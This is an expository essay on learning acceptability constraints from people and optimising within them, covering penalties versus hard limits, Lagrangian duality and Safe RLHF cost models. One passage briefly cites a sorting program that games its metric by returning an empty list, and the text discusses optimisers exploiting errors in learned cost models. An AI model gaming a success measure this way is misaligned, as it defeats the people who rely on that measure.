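# Using Acceptability Constraints Learned from People in Safe Decision-Making

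## Choosing the best behaviour among those people accept

Constrained optimisation is the search for the option that does best on one measure while staying within limits on others. Engineers usually know the limits before they start, such as the load a bridge has to carry or the charge a battery can hold. Limits that come from people are harder to write down. No handbook lists how close a self-driving car may pass to a cyclist before its passengers find the ride frightening. To keep the car within that limit, a designer has to ask people, then turn a modest number of answers into a rule that also applies to manoeuvres the questions didn't cover.

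A system's stakeholders are the people or groups whose judgement should limit its behaviour, and an acceptability constraint is the condition a behaviour must meet to be acceptable to them. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) gives the example of a driver who may want to get home as fast as possible, but is constrained by laws and social norms that limit speed and dangerous driving. Rossi and Mattei warn that a machine with full freedom to choose how it reaches a goal can do so in a way the affected community would not accept. Another of their examples is a film recommender for children. A parent may want to exclude some films even though they might earn high ratings, so the parent gives examples of films the children may and may not watch, and the system has to learn the boundary from those examples.

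### The formal problem

Let x stand for one behaviour out of a set X that the system could carry out. The objective f(x) is the quantity to make as large as possible. The acceptability score g(x) measures how objectionable the behaviour is, so lower is better, and the threshold τ is the value beyond which stakeholders no longer accept it. The task is to

maximise f(x) over all x in X, subject to g(x) ≤ τ.

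The feasible set consists of the behaviours with g(x) ≤ τ. If there are several constraints, a behaviour must satisfy all of them to be in the set. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, give the example of an ethical rule against killing, which removes every scenario in which somebody dies, however attractive it is otherwise. The feasible set can be empty, since the constraints may rule out every behaviour.

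Suppose a system has three options, and stakeholders accept a harm of at most 4.

| Option | Benefit f | Harm g | Acceptable (harm at most 4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | No |
| B | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0 | Yes |

Option A has the largest benefit but is not acceptable. Of the two acceptable options, B and C, B has the larger benefit, so it is the best single choice. Its harm is exactly at the threshold, which is common in constrained problems because options with more benefit tend to cause more harm. As a result, if the designer overestimates B's harm even slightly, the choice changes to C and the benefit halves.

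The problem is trivial when the whole table is known, but the harm column starts out empty. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) describes a car manufacturer with a set of ready-made controllers that can each drive the car to its destination. Travel time is easy to specify and compute, but evaluating perceived safety and comfort may require feedback from drivers and passengers, and each trial takes time and money. In the paper's other example, a manufacturer wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookie and let customers try it to find out whether they like it.

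In the formal version, X is a finite list of options that the designer describes by numerical features, and both f and g are weighted sums of those features. The designer knows the weights in f but not those in g. Trying an option yields its g value plus random noise, and the aim is to identify the best feasible option in as few trials as possible. The trials take place in simulation, so trying a terrible controller does no harm, and only the final recommendation has to satisfy the constraint.

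Dividing the problem into a known objective and an unknown constraint is an assumption that does not hold in every application. A designer can compute travel time, but people have to judge a chatbot's answer for helpfulness as well as acceptability. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that existing methods for learning constraints from people require someone to separate the task from the safety requirement beforehand, for instance by collecting a different kind of label for each. When people only state which of two behaviours they prefer, their answers may mix task and safety considerations in unknown proportions.

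### A loop of four steps

In practice the work runs as a loop.

1. The designer puts queries to stakeholders. A query is a single question, for example whether a particular proposed manoeuvre is acceptable. Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations can serve as well.
2. The designer fits a cost model to the answers. This is an estimate of g that covers every behaviour in X, including those outside the queries.
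3. An optimiser searches for the behaviour with the highest f among those that the cost model rates as acceptable.
4. The designer shows the chosen behaviour to stakeholders. If they reject it, their answer joins the data and the loop starts again.

Lindner and colleagues first learn the constraint and then recommend an option, which covers the first three steps. They replace the fourth step, a final check, with a stopping rule. They compute a confidence interval for each estimate of g (a range that very probably contains the true value) and stop when no remaining option could be both acceptable and better than the best one already known to be acceptable. The rule is sound if g is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If passengers object to some combination of speed and closeness that no weighted sum can express, the intervals may be narrow and still miss the true value, and a final check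 is needed to detect the error.

Learning and optimisation affect each other. The decision, for example, determines which facts about g matter. Suppose the designer already knows that B is acceptable. C's harm is then irrelevant because C offers less benefit than B, and the only useful query is whether people accept A. Lindner and colleagues therefore do not try to sort every option into acceptable and unacceptable.

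Optimisation tends to pick out behaviours about which the cost model has little data and is wrong. If the model estimates A's harm at 3 instead of 9, A looks acceptable and is chosen because it has the highest benefit. An error of the same size on C, estimating its harm at 6 instead of 0, changes nothing, because B would be chosen anyway. The errors that affect the choice are therefore disproportionately false acceptances, in which the learned constraint admits a behaviour that is truly unacceptable. The danger grows with the number of options and is worst for extreme behaviours, which score high on the objective and seldom appear in ordinary data. Rossi and Mattei list similar incidents, such as a sorting program that always returned an empty list because the evaluation metric counted an empty list as sorted. That program exploited a badly written measure of success rather than a learned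 constraint, so the case is more an analogy than direct evidence.

### Limits on outcomes, averages and probabilities

The limit "harm may be at most 4" is clear enough when the system picks one option whose harm is certain. It becomes ambiguous when chance is involved, either because the world is unpredictable or because the system itself chooses at random. A lottery is a random choice among options with stated probabilities. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the system's action in each situation. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power plant whose policy determines, for each combination of current price and demand, whether to raise or lower the price and which neighbourhoods, if any, to cut off.

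With lotteries allowed, the same three options have three different best answers, depending on what exactly has to stay within bounds.

| Limit | Best choice | Average benefit | Average harm | Chance that harm exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at most 4 in every outcome | B always | 6 | 4 | 0% |
| Harm at most 4 on average | A with probability 4/9, C with probability 5/9 | 6.1 | 4 | 44% |
| Harm above 4 with probability at most 10% | A with probability 1/10, B with probability 9/10 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 10% |

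The lottery between A and C gives slightly more benefit than B and meets the average limit exactly, but it causes a harm of 9 nearly half the time. The lottery between A and B causes that harm only one time in ten, yet it breaks the average limit. So neither a limit on the average nor a limit on the probability is always stricter than the other, while a limit on every outcome implies both.

The right kind of limit depends on how the harm falls on people. If each trip carries a different passenger, the one who draws A gets the full 9, and other passengers' smooth rides do not make up for it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the medical example of a ceiling on the dose at each step of a treatment, where a low dose tomorrow does not undo an overdose today. Learning under such limits is much harder because the policy has to stay within them at every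 step, regardless of chance. Engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter. Other harms do add up over time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car whose total energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds. Limiting the average is not enough even here, because a car that uses exactly one battery's worth on average will strand its driver on many of its trips. The natural requirement is that the total exceeds the battery's capacity only with some small probability. Greene and colleagues propose such limits, called chance constraints, to bound the risk that an agent violates an ethical rule in an uncertain world.

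Much of the technical literature nonetheless works with averages. In its usual form the limit applies to the expected running total of a cost c over a sequence of situations s and actions a:

E[ Σ γ^h · c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ ξ.

Here h counts the steps, γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight, and ξ is the threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this form is popular because it resembles the way the field already writes expected reward. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) drops the expectation and requires the running total to stay below the threshold on practically every run, which is stricter.

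A designer can limit the probability of a violation by limiting an average cost, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how. Without discounting, the cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. If that number is at most 0.1, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most 0.1, because every run with a violation has a count of at least 1. The reverse does not hold, so this method can be more cautious than necessary. For example, a policy that goes wrong on 5% of runs, with ten violations each time, has an expected count of 0.5, so the limit on the average would rule it out even though it meets the 10% limit on probability.

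Two other percentages are easy to confuse with a limit on the probability of violation. The 95% in the cookie example is a share of customers, and the remaining 5% may dislike every cookie. The other 95% is a statistical confidence level. Lindner and colleagues set their method to return the correct option with at least that probability, where the randomness comes from noisy answers. Up to one learning run in twenty may therefore return the wrong controller, and if that controller is unacceptable, it will be unacceptable on every trip it drives.

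### Where the problem comes from

Minimum standards entered the theory of choice as a rival to maximising. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices can rank all outcomes and compute the best one. He suggested that they set an aspiration level and look for an option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as acceptable and turn down anything less. When a choice has several aspects or concerns several people, each pay-off has its own minimum, and an option is satisfactory if it reaches all of them. A draft of the paper (Simon, 1953) included three kinds of standard: a minimum for every possible outcome, a minimum for the average, and a maximum probability of falling short. The 1955 article omits the last two.

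Simon also saw that a standard reduces the information needed to make a choice. In two chess positions that he examined, sixteen moves of play allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search for a clearly won position needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. He also observed that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so a fixed threshold τ learned from people this year may not match their standards next year.

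Simon replaced maximising with meeting standards, while control theory combined the two. A Markov decision process models a sequence of choices in which each action brings a reward and leads, with some probability, to a new situation. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. The best policy for such a problem often has to choose some actions at random. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if any feasible policy exists for a problem with M constraints on expected totals, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. The table of lotteries gives a small example, in which the best choice under one limit on the average mixed two options instead of using one.

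In that tradition the designer writes the costs down. The idea of asking people for only as much of this information as the decision requires comes from research on auctions. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) studied an auctioneer who must divide a set of items between bidders and can ask each of them what a given bundle is worth. They noted that the theory of learning from queries uses the same kind of question to recover an entire unknown function, whereas the auctioneer needs only the best division. If a collector would pay $100 for the complete set but no more than $50 for any set with a piece missing, and the other bidder would pay at most $50 even for everything, the collector should get all the items, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know the exact value of any smaller bundle. However, they proved that for one natural family of preferences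 the number of questions needed still grows exponentially with the square root of the number of items.

Lindner and colleagues study a single choice rather than a sequence of choices. Their learner maximises a known objective within a limit that people supply, and asks only about options that could still be the best. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) has no known objective. Its learner receives no scores, only remarks in ordinary language that may reveal a violated requirement, and has to find a region of options where every hidden requirement is met.

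## Writing acceptability as a constraint or as a penalty

A designer who does not want to fix a limit can subtract harm from benefit instead. The task is then to

maximise f(x) − λg(x) over all x in X,

where the weight λ ≥ 0 is an exchange rate, the amount of benefit that cancels one unit of harm. The formula contains no threshold, so a large enough benefit can justify any behaviour. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, attribute the popularity of such penalties in deep learning to convenience: they give a single score that standard training software can optimise directly. Under some conditions a penalty and a constraint lead to the same choice. The three options A, B and C are enough to show that this can fail.

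### A choice that no penalty makes

| Option | Benefit f | Harm g | Penalised score | λ = 0.7 | λ = 7/9 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 − 9λ | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 − 4λ | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With harm limited to 4, the best single option is B. Under a penalty with weight λ, B beats A only if 6 − 4λ > 10 − 9λ, which requires λ above 0.8, and beats C only if 6 − 4λ > 3, which requires λ below 0.75. No weight meets both conditions, so the penalty never selects B. As λ rises past 7/9, the choice changes from A, with a harm of 9, to C, with none.

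Plotting benefit against harm shows why the jump occurs. The straight line from C to A passes through a benefit of 6.11 at harm 4, and B, with a benefit of 6, lies just below it. A penalty can never select an option that lies below a line joining two others. If B's benefit were 6.2, B would lie above the line, but a designer would still have to set the weight within the narrow range between 0.76 and 0.8 for B to be selected.

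The problem can also arise with a continuous range of options instead of just three. Ramirez and colleagues let x vary from 0 to π/2 and minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty with a weight below 1, the solution is x = π/2, where sin x is largest. If the weight is above 1, the solution is x = 0, where sin x is zero. No weight produces the correct answer, x = arcsin ε, which lies between these extremes.

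### The Lagrangian and the price of a limit

The link between the two forms is the Lagrangian, which puts the threshold back into the penalised score:

L(x, λ) = f(x) − λ(g(x) − τ).

Suppose the designer picks x and an opponent then picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If x is within the limit, g(x) − τ is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to f(x). If x exceeds the limit, the opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising λ without bound. A designer who maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem exactly.

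We can also reverse the order and choose λ before x. For a fixed λ, the term λτ is constant, so maximising L over x is the same as maximising the penalised score. The resulting maximum, d(λ), is never lower than the constrained optimum, because L(x, λ) is at least f(x) for every acceptable x. The Lagrange multiplier is the λ that minimises this upper bound.

For the three options with τ = 4, the values of L are 10 − 5λ for A, 6 for B and 3 + 4λ for C. The maximum of these values is lowest at λ = 7/9, where it equals 6.11. The duality gap is the difference between 6.11 and the value of the constrained optimum, B, which is 6, so the gap is 0.11. When the gap is zero, the constrained optimum also maximises the penalised score for some λ.

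Lotteries close the gap if the limit applies to average harm. The earlier lottery between A and C, with A at probability 4/9, reaches the bound of 6.11. For any limit τ between 0 and 9, the best lottery has a benefit of 3 + 7τ/9. Tightening the limit from 4 to 3 therefore reduces the benefit by 7/9 of a unit, so the multiplier measures how much benefit is lost by tightening the limit. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) interprets the multiplier in the same way, as the sensitivity of the optimum to changes in the constraint. If the limit were 12, even A would satisfy it, and the multiplier would be zero.

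Without lotteries, tightening the limit does not cause losses at a steady rate. Tightening it from 8 to 5 loses nothing because B remains the best choice, but tightening it from 4 to 3.9 loses 3 units because C replaces B.

### When the two forms agree

Ramirez and colleagues show that a suitable weight exists for convex problems that have a Lagrange multiplier. Roughly, a problem is convex if the designer can blend any two options and the blend does at least as well as their average on both benefit and harm. An option like B then cannot lie below the line between two others.

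Problems that involve sequences of actions are not convex in the policy, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero if the limits apply to expected totals, policies may be random, rewards are bounded, and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. The proof takes the best policies for two different limits and constructs a third whose visits to situations and actions are a weighted average of theirs. Its expected benefit and harm are then the same weighted average, so the graph of best benefit against the limit never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. Varying the penalty weights therefore gives the same trade-offs as varying the limits.

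A designer who knows the right weight may still not have the right policy. At λ = 7/9, A, C and every lottery between them score exactly 3, so maximising the penalised score does not favour choosing A with probability 4/9 over always choosing A. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the optimal multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The constrained optimum may need randomness, but a problem with a single combined reward always has an optimal policy without it.

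*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle area between them. From the middle it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. If the penalised version puts a weight below 1 on both regions, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves less than the required two-thirds for the regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies score the same.

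Their solution keeps adjusting the weights while the agent operates. The weight on a neglected region grows until the agent returns there, so over a long run the share of time spent in each region meets the requirements. At any given moment, however, the agent may be following a policy that would break the requirements if it continued. This is harmless in a patrol task, but not for a person who encounters the system while it is following such a policy.

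### What a limit on the average leaves out

The two forms are therefore equivalent only when the limit applies to average harm, and they give different choices when each passenger needs protection. If harm must stay at or below 4 on every trip, the lottery is ruled out and B is again the best choice, but no weight on average harm selects it.

Averages are even less informative when there are several limits. Boero and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy every limit on average even if there is no region of its inputs where it satisfies them all. Suppose noise and jolting must each average at most 4. If half the trips have noise 8 and no jolting, and the other half have jolting 8 and no noise, both averages are 4, but every trip exceeds one of the limits.

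The alternative is to apply the limit to every case. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, do this when fine-tuning small language models, for instance by requiring a high probability of refusal for each harmful request. Their method gives each training example its own multiplier, instead of the single multiplier an average limit has for the whole dataset, so the multiplier can grow where the limit is hardest to meet. In three tasks, including safety in following instructions, they report that extreme violations were smaller and performance was largely preserved. Rare cases remain difficult because, as Boero and colleagues explain, a very large multiplier marks a kind of case that strongly affects the optimum but is unlikely to appear in a finite sample.

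### Carrying a limit to a new task

The right weight depends on how much the system can gain by causing harm, which changes with the task. At λ = 1, the original scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so the system chooses C, the most cautious option. If the trip becomes urgent and every benefit doubles, the scores become 11 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C, and the same weight selects A, the most harmful option. A limit of 4 selects B in both cases.

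Lindner and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with a three-lane road. In the base scenario, the car's goal was to keep a target speed. In the second, it had to pull over to the right. In the third, the goal was the same as in the base scenario, but three vehicles blocked the road. The acceptability score was a weighted sum of violations, with weights of 0.8 for getting too close to other cars, 0.5 for driving backwards, 0.3 each for speeding and leaving the road, and small weights for lane-keeping and alignment. The limit on the total was 1 in all three scenarios.

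The λ that gave the best controller within the limit differed between scenarios. With the λ tuned for the base scenario, the car failed to pull over when that was its new goal, because the penalty outweighed the goal. On the blocked road, it tried to drive between the vehicles to keep its speed. With the constraint, which needed no retuning, the car pulled over safely in the first scenario and stopped before the blockage in the second. In every scenario, even the smallest λ that kept the car within the limit gave less reward than the constraint did. Options placed like B would produce that result, but gaps between the weights that Lindner and colleagues tried might also produce it.

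Lindner and colleagues computed the controllers in advance and simulated the preferences with weights set by hand, without asking any passengers. They also used the same limit throughout, which assumes that what people accept does not depend on the goal or the road. If passengers would tolerate a closer pass when the car is making way for an ambulance, the limit needs retuning too. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed penalty reproduces a fixed limit poorly, but it can't show that passengers have fixed limits.

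Retuning a penalty weight is possible but can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. An algorithm that adjusts the weight during training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. They also argue that a stated limit helps accountability, because anyone can check a model against it and raising it is visible, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

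### The dispute over hard thresholds

The case for penalties is strongest just beyond the threshold. If we add an option D with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 4.1, a limit of 4 rules out D and leaves B, giving up 14 units of benefit to avoid 0.1 of harm. Any penalty weight up to about 4.1 selects D. If the harm score comes from a model fitted to people's answers, 0.1 may well be smaller than the model's error, in which case the designer can't tell whether D exceeds the limit. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept that a hard limit can draw a sharper boundary than the problem warrants when the quantity is a soft preference or has no clear threshold.

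Hard limits may also leave no feasible option. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) raises this problem for forecasting models, which may be unable to meet every error target if the targets are too strict. A penalty always yields an answer, but that answer may be only the least bad of several unacceptable behaviours, and its penalised score doesn't show this. An impossible limit is easier to detect when an algorithm adjusts the penalty's weight, or multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the limit is impossible to meet. An answer can still be useful in that case, because a moving car has to do something and stopping in its lane may also be unacceptable.

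Someone also has to justify setting the threshold at 4 rather than 5. With a penalty, they have to justify λ instead, and few passengers could say how many minutes of travel time make up for one unit of fright. A threshold is easier to discuss because the designer can show people behaviours just above and below it. Deciding whose judgement should count when people disagree is a separate problem.

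Several proposals keep the threshold but soften it. One is to allow slack u, an amount by which the behaviour may exceed the limit, at a stated cost c(u):

maximise f(x) − c(u) subject to g(x) ≤ τ + u and u ≥ 0.

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes this approach, known as resilient constrained learning, as a way to ensure that a solution exists. Under the rule in *Loss Shaping Constraints*, the limit is relaxed until the gain from a little more slack equals the added penalty. Hounie and colleagues use the penalty βu², where u is the slack and a larger β enforces the limit more strictly.

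With β = 1, D needs 0.1 of slack, which gives it a penalty of 0.01 and a score of 19.99. A needs 5, which gives it a penalty of 25 and a score of −15, while B scores 6. So D is chosen, and without D the choice is B, which the ordinary penalty could never select. Slack also allows a choice when no option meets the limit. If only A and B are available and the limit is 3, the choice is B, with an excess of 1 that the designer can report.

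The squared cost barely penalises a small excess, so an optimiser will tend to settle slightly over the limit even when it gains very little. For example, an option with benefit 6.1 and harm 4.1 would score 6.09 and displace B. A cost proportional to the slack avoids this. At 2 units of benefit per unit of slack, the same option scores 5.9 and loses to B, while D still wins with 19.8. Boero and colleagues find that a proportional cost tends to relax the limit in only a few cases and leave it intact elsewhere. Such a cost is itself a penalty, but it applies only above the threshold, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

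Even when slack is penalized, a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty for severe harm. An option with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 9 would be chosen under either penalty. Allowing violations with a small probability does not fix this because, as Hounie and colleagues object, it treats all violations alike regardless of size. A designer can instead allow slack only up to a second, higher limit that no benefit can override. This restores a sharp boundary, but a defender of penalties who objected to it would have to argue for allowing severe harm rather than an extra 0.1.

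Another way to handle an empty feasible set is to rank the constraints. If a car can't satisfy every limit, it violates the least important one, perhaps crossing a solid line to avoid passing close to a pedestrian. Ranking doesn't help with D, because benefit still ranks below the limit. It can also force a large breach of a minor limit to avoid a tiny breach of a major one.

Rossi and Mattei, who give ethical principles priority over preferences, describe two systems that relax this priority. One represents a person's preferences and the ethical principles as two orderings of the options and measures the distance between them. If the orderings are close, the agent follows the preferences. Otherwise it works through the preference ordering until it finds a decision close enough to what the principles recommend. Each comparison needs a threshold, so the designer must justify two numbers instead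 of one. The other system, the children's film recommender, has an adjustable parameter that runs from following only the learned boundary to following only the reward. Any setting in between is again a weight, and its effect on harm is hard to know without trying it.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for soft preferences. When acceptability is learned from people, it may not be clear from their feedback which of the two they mean. A passenger who says that the car must never do that again has stated a limit, but if a passenger rates the ride three out of seven, somebody still has to decide how low a rating makes a ride unacceptable.

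## Turning people's feedback into a constraint

To apply a limit to behaviours that nobody has judged, a designer has to learn a scale of how objectionable behaviours are relative to one another, and the threshold on that scale beyond which they are unacceptable. The threshold is not identifiable from ratings alone, meaning that no number of ratings would determine it. Other kinds of feedback can determine the threshold but not the rest of the scale.

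### Answers and ratings

If stakeholders never err, accepting a behaviour x means that g(x) ≤ τ and rejecting it means that g(x) > τ. With well-chosen queries, a learner can sometimes recover the whole boundary exactly. But a passenger gives the same "no" to a ride slightly over the limit and to one far over it, so error-free answers never show how far a behaviour exceeds the limit. A designer who wants to allow small violations with a penalty needs to know that distance.

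Errors in people's answers can show how far a ride is from the limit of what they accept. Suppose a passenger accepts ride x with probability σ(τ − g(x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The passenger then accepts a ride at the threshold τ half the time, and a ride accepted 90% of the time lies 2.2 units inside the limit. This works only if people's errors follow the assumed curve. Pooling answers from many people can also mislead, because a 50% acceptance rate may mean that every passenger is undecided or that half always accept and half always refuse. The designer can tell these cases apart by asking the same people more than once.

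Ratings show how far apart a person considers two rides to be, but each person uses the scale differently. Two passengers may both rate a ride at three although only one would refuse to repeat it. The designer can find where each passenger's threshold for acceptability falls on the scale by also asking which of the rated rides were acceptable. If a passenger accepts every ride rated four or more and refuses every ride rated three or less, the threshold lies between three and four. It may move if a frightening ride changes how the passenger uses the scale.

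The wording of a question also affects which threshold it measures. A designer who mixes answers to "Was the ride acceptable?" and "Did you feel in danger?" will fit a limit that matches neither threshold. Acceptability also depends on context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where a small gap between cars may be fine in slow, dense traffic but not at high speed in bad weather. If the cost model's only input is the size of the gap, it will average over these conditions and accept gaps that are too small in the rain. Designers therefore have to state the conditions in their questions and include them as inputs to the model.

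### Why comparisons cannot locate the threshold

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. The standard way to interpret comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If c(y) is the cost model's score for behaviour y, the probability that a person judges y more harmful than z is

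P(y more harmful than z) = σ(c(y) − c(z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The designer fits c by choosing the scores that make the observed judgements most probable.

Adding a constant k to every score doesn't change the predicted comparisons, because (c(y) + k) − (c(z) + k) = c(y) − c(z). The three cost models below make the same prediction for every comparison between the responses u, v and w. For example, they all predict that people will judge v more harmful than u 82% of the time, and w more harmful than u 95% of the time.

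| Cost model | c(u) | c(v) | c(w) | Acceptable if the threshold is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | u |
| Original minus 3 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | u, v and w |
| Original plus 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | None |

Collecting more comparisons, however many, would not help to choose between these models because only differences between scores are identifiable from pairwise data, as Liu, Shi and Sun state in general terms.

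The problem goes further with language models, because annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The constant can then differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any prediction. For example, two answers about baking bread may both be harmless, while two answers about making a bomb may both be dangerous. If people choose between the answers in each pair with the same probabilities, we cannot tell from the comparisons which pair is dangerous. A limit on the average cost over all prompts then combines scores that have no common zero.

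### How Safe RLHF fixes zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solve this by collecting a second kind of answer. Their method trains a language model to be as helpful as possible under a limit on harm that comes from a cost model. Annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank responses to the same prompt by harm and, separately, by helpfulness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a complete, well-organised answer ranks as more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

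Let y be the more harmful response in a pair and z the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The cost model's loss on this pair, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = −log σ(c(y) − c(z)) − log σ(s_y · c(y)) − log σ(s_z · c(z)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as y's cost rises relative to z's. The second term falls as c(y) moves further onto the side of zero that matches y's label, and the third does the same for z. Dai and colleagues interpret the labels as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary, with a cost of 0. Labeling a response unsafe means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, so the whole loss still follows the Bradley–Terry model.

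Suppose annotators label y unsafe and z safe, and keep the difference between the two costs at 2.

| c(y) | c(z) | Comparison term | Label term for y | Label term for z | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

The comparison term is the same in every row. The label terms rise when either response's cost is on the wrong side of zero, so the total is lowest when zero is halfway between the two costs. If annotators had labelled both responses unsafe, the label terms would keep falling as both costs rose, and nothing in this pair would limit the rise. The data therefore locate zero well only where people have labelled some responses safe and similar ones unsafe.

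That boundary depends on the annotators' instructions. If a hospital added a fifteenth category, some labels would change from safe to unsafe and zero would move, even if every ranking stayed the same. The paid annotators may also set the boundary in a different place than the stakeholders would.

In later work, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) fit the cost model to comparisons alone and let the user set the threshold. They object that the label terms artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. Their objection has some force, because the label terms never reach zero and so keep pushing a barely safe and a barely unsafe response apart even if comparisons show little difference between them. Without labels, however, the user's threshold has no fixed meaning.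 At a threshold of −1, the first of the three cost models above accepts only u and the second accepts everything. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, their method will not return a language model whose average learned cost is above the threshold, but this does not guarantee that people would find responses at the threshold acceptable.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) sets the threshold to 0 for simplicity. This is harmless because subtracting the threshold τ from every cost moves it to 0, but the designer first has to know τ on the learned scale. The designer can find τ by fitting the comparisons alone and then asking people to label a sample of responses as safe or unsafe. A single correction removes a shift that is the same for all prompts, but not one that varies between them.

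### How well cost models agree with people

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds and tested it on annotated data. The models ranked 74% to 76% of the test pairs in the same order as the annotators. They matched the safe/unsafe labels in 96% of cases in the first round, 85% in the second and 86% in the third. The first round used prompts mainly from existing safety datasets. From the second round onwards, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Agreement with the labels fell when these prompts were added, which suggests that a cost model can look more accurate than it is until somebody attacks it, although the test data also changed between rounds. A single model trained on balanced data from all three rounds ranked 70% of pairs correctly and matched 86% of the labels.

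These figures are from 2023 and concern answers from a language model with seven billion parameters. A cost model built on a stronger language model might do better, but disagreement among annotators limits the possible improvement. Annotators in the same project agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. If this figure applies to the comparisons, and annotators judge independently, even a perfect predictor would match a randomly chosen annotator at most about 79% of the time. A ranking accuracy of 75% may therefore be close to the best possible.

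Asking about helpfulness and harm separately can raise that ceiling. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, agreement was 61.7%, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety on separate questions. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the annotations approved at least 90% of them with separate questions and fewer than 80% with the single one. People apparently weigh helpfulness against harm differently, and a single answer doesn't show which consideration decided it.

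### Choosing a threshold when errors have different prices

Overall accuracy treats both kinds of error alike, although a false acceptance may injure somebody while a false rejection usually costs only some benefit. Let p be the probability that a response is unsafe, a the price of accepting an unsafe response and b the price of rejecting a safe one. Accepting is the better choice if p·a < (1 − p)·b. If the cost model's σ(c) is a correct estimate of p, this is the same as

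c < −log(a/b), with the natural logarithm.

A threshold of zero is therefore appropriate only if the two errors are equally bad. If a false acceptance is 50 times as bad as a false rejection, the designer should accept a response only if its cost is below −3.9, which means a probability of harm below about 2%.

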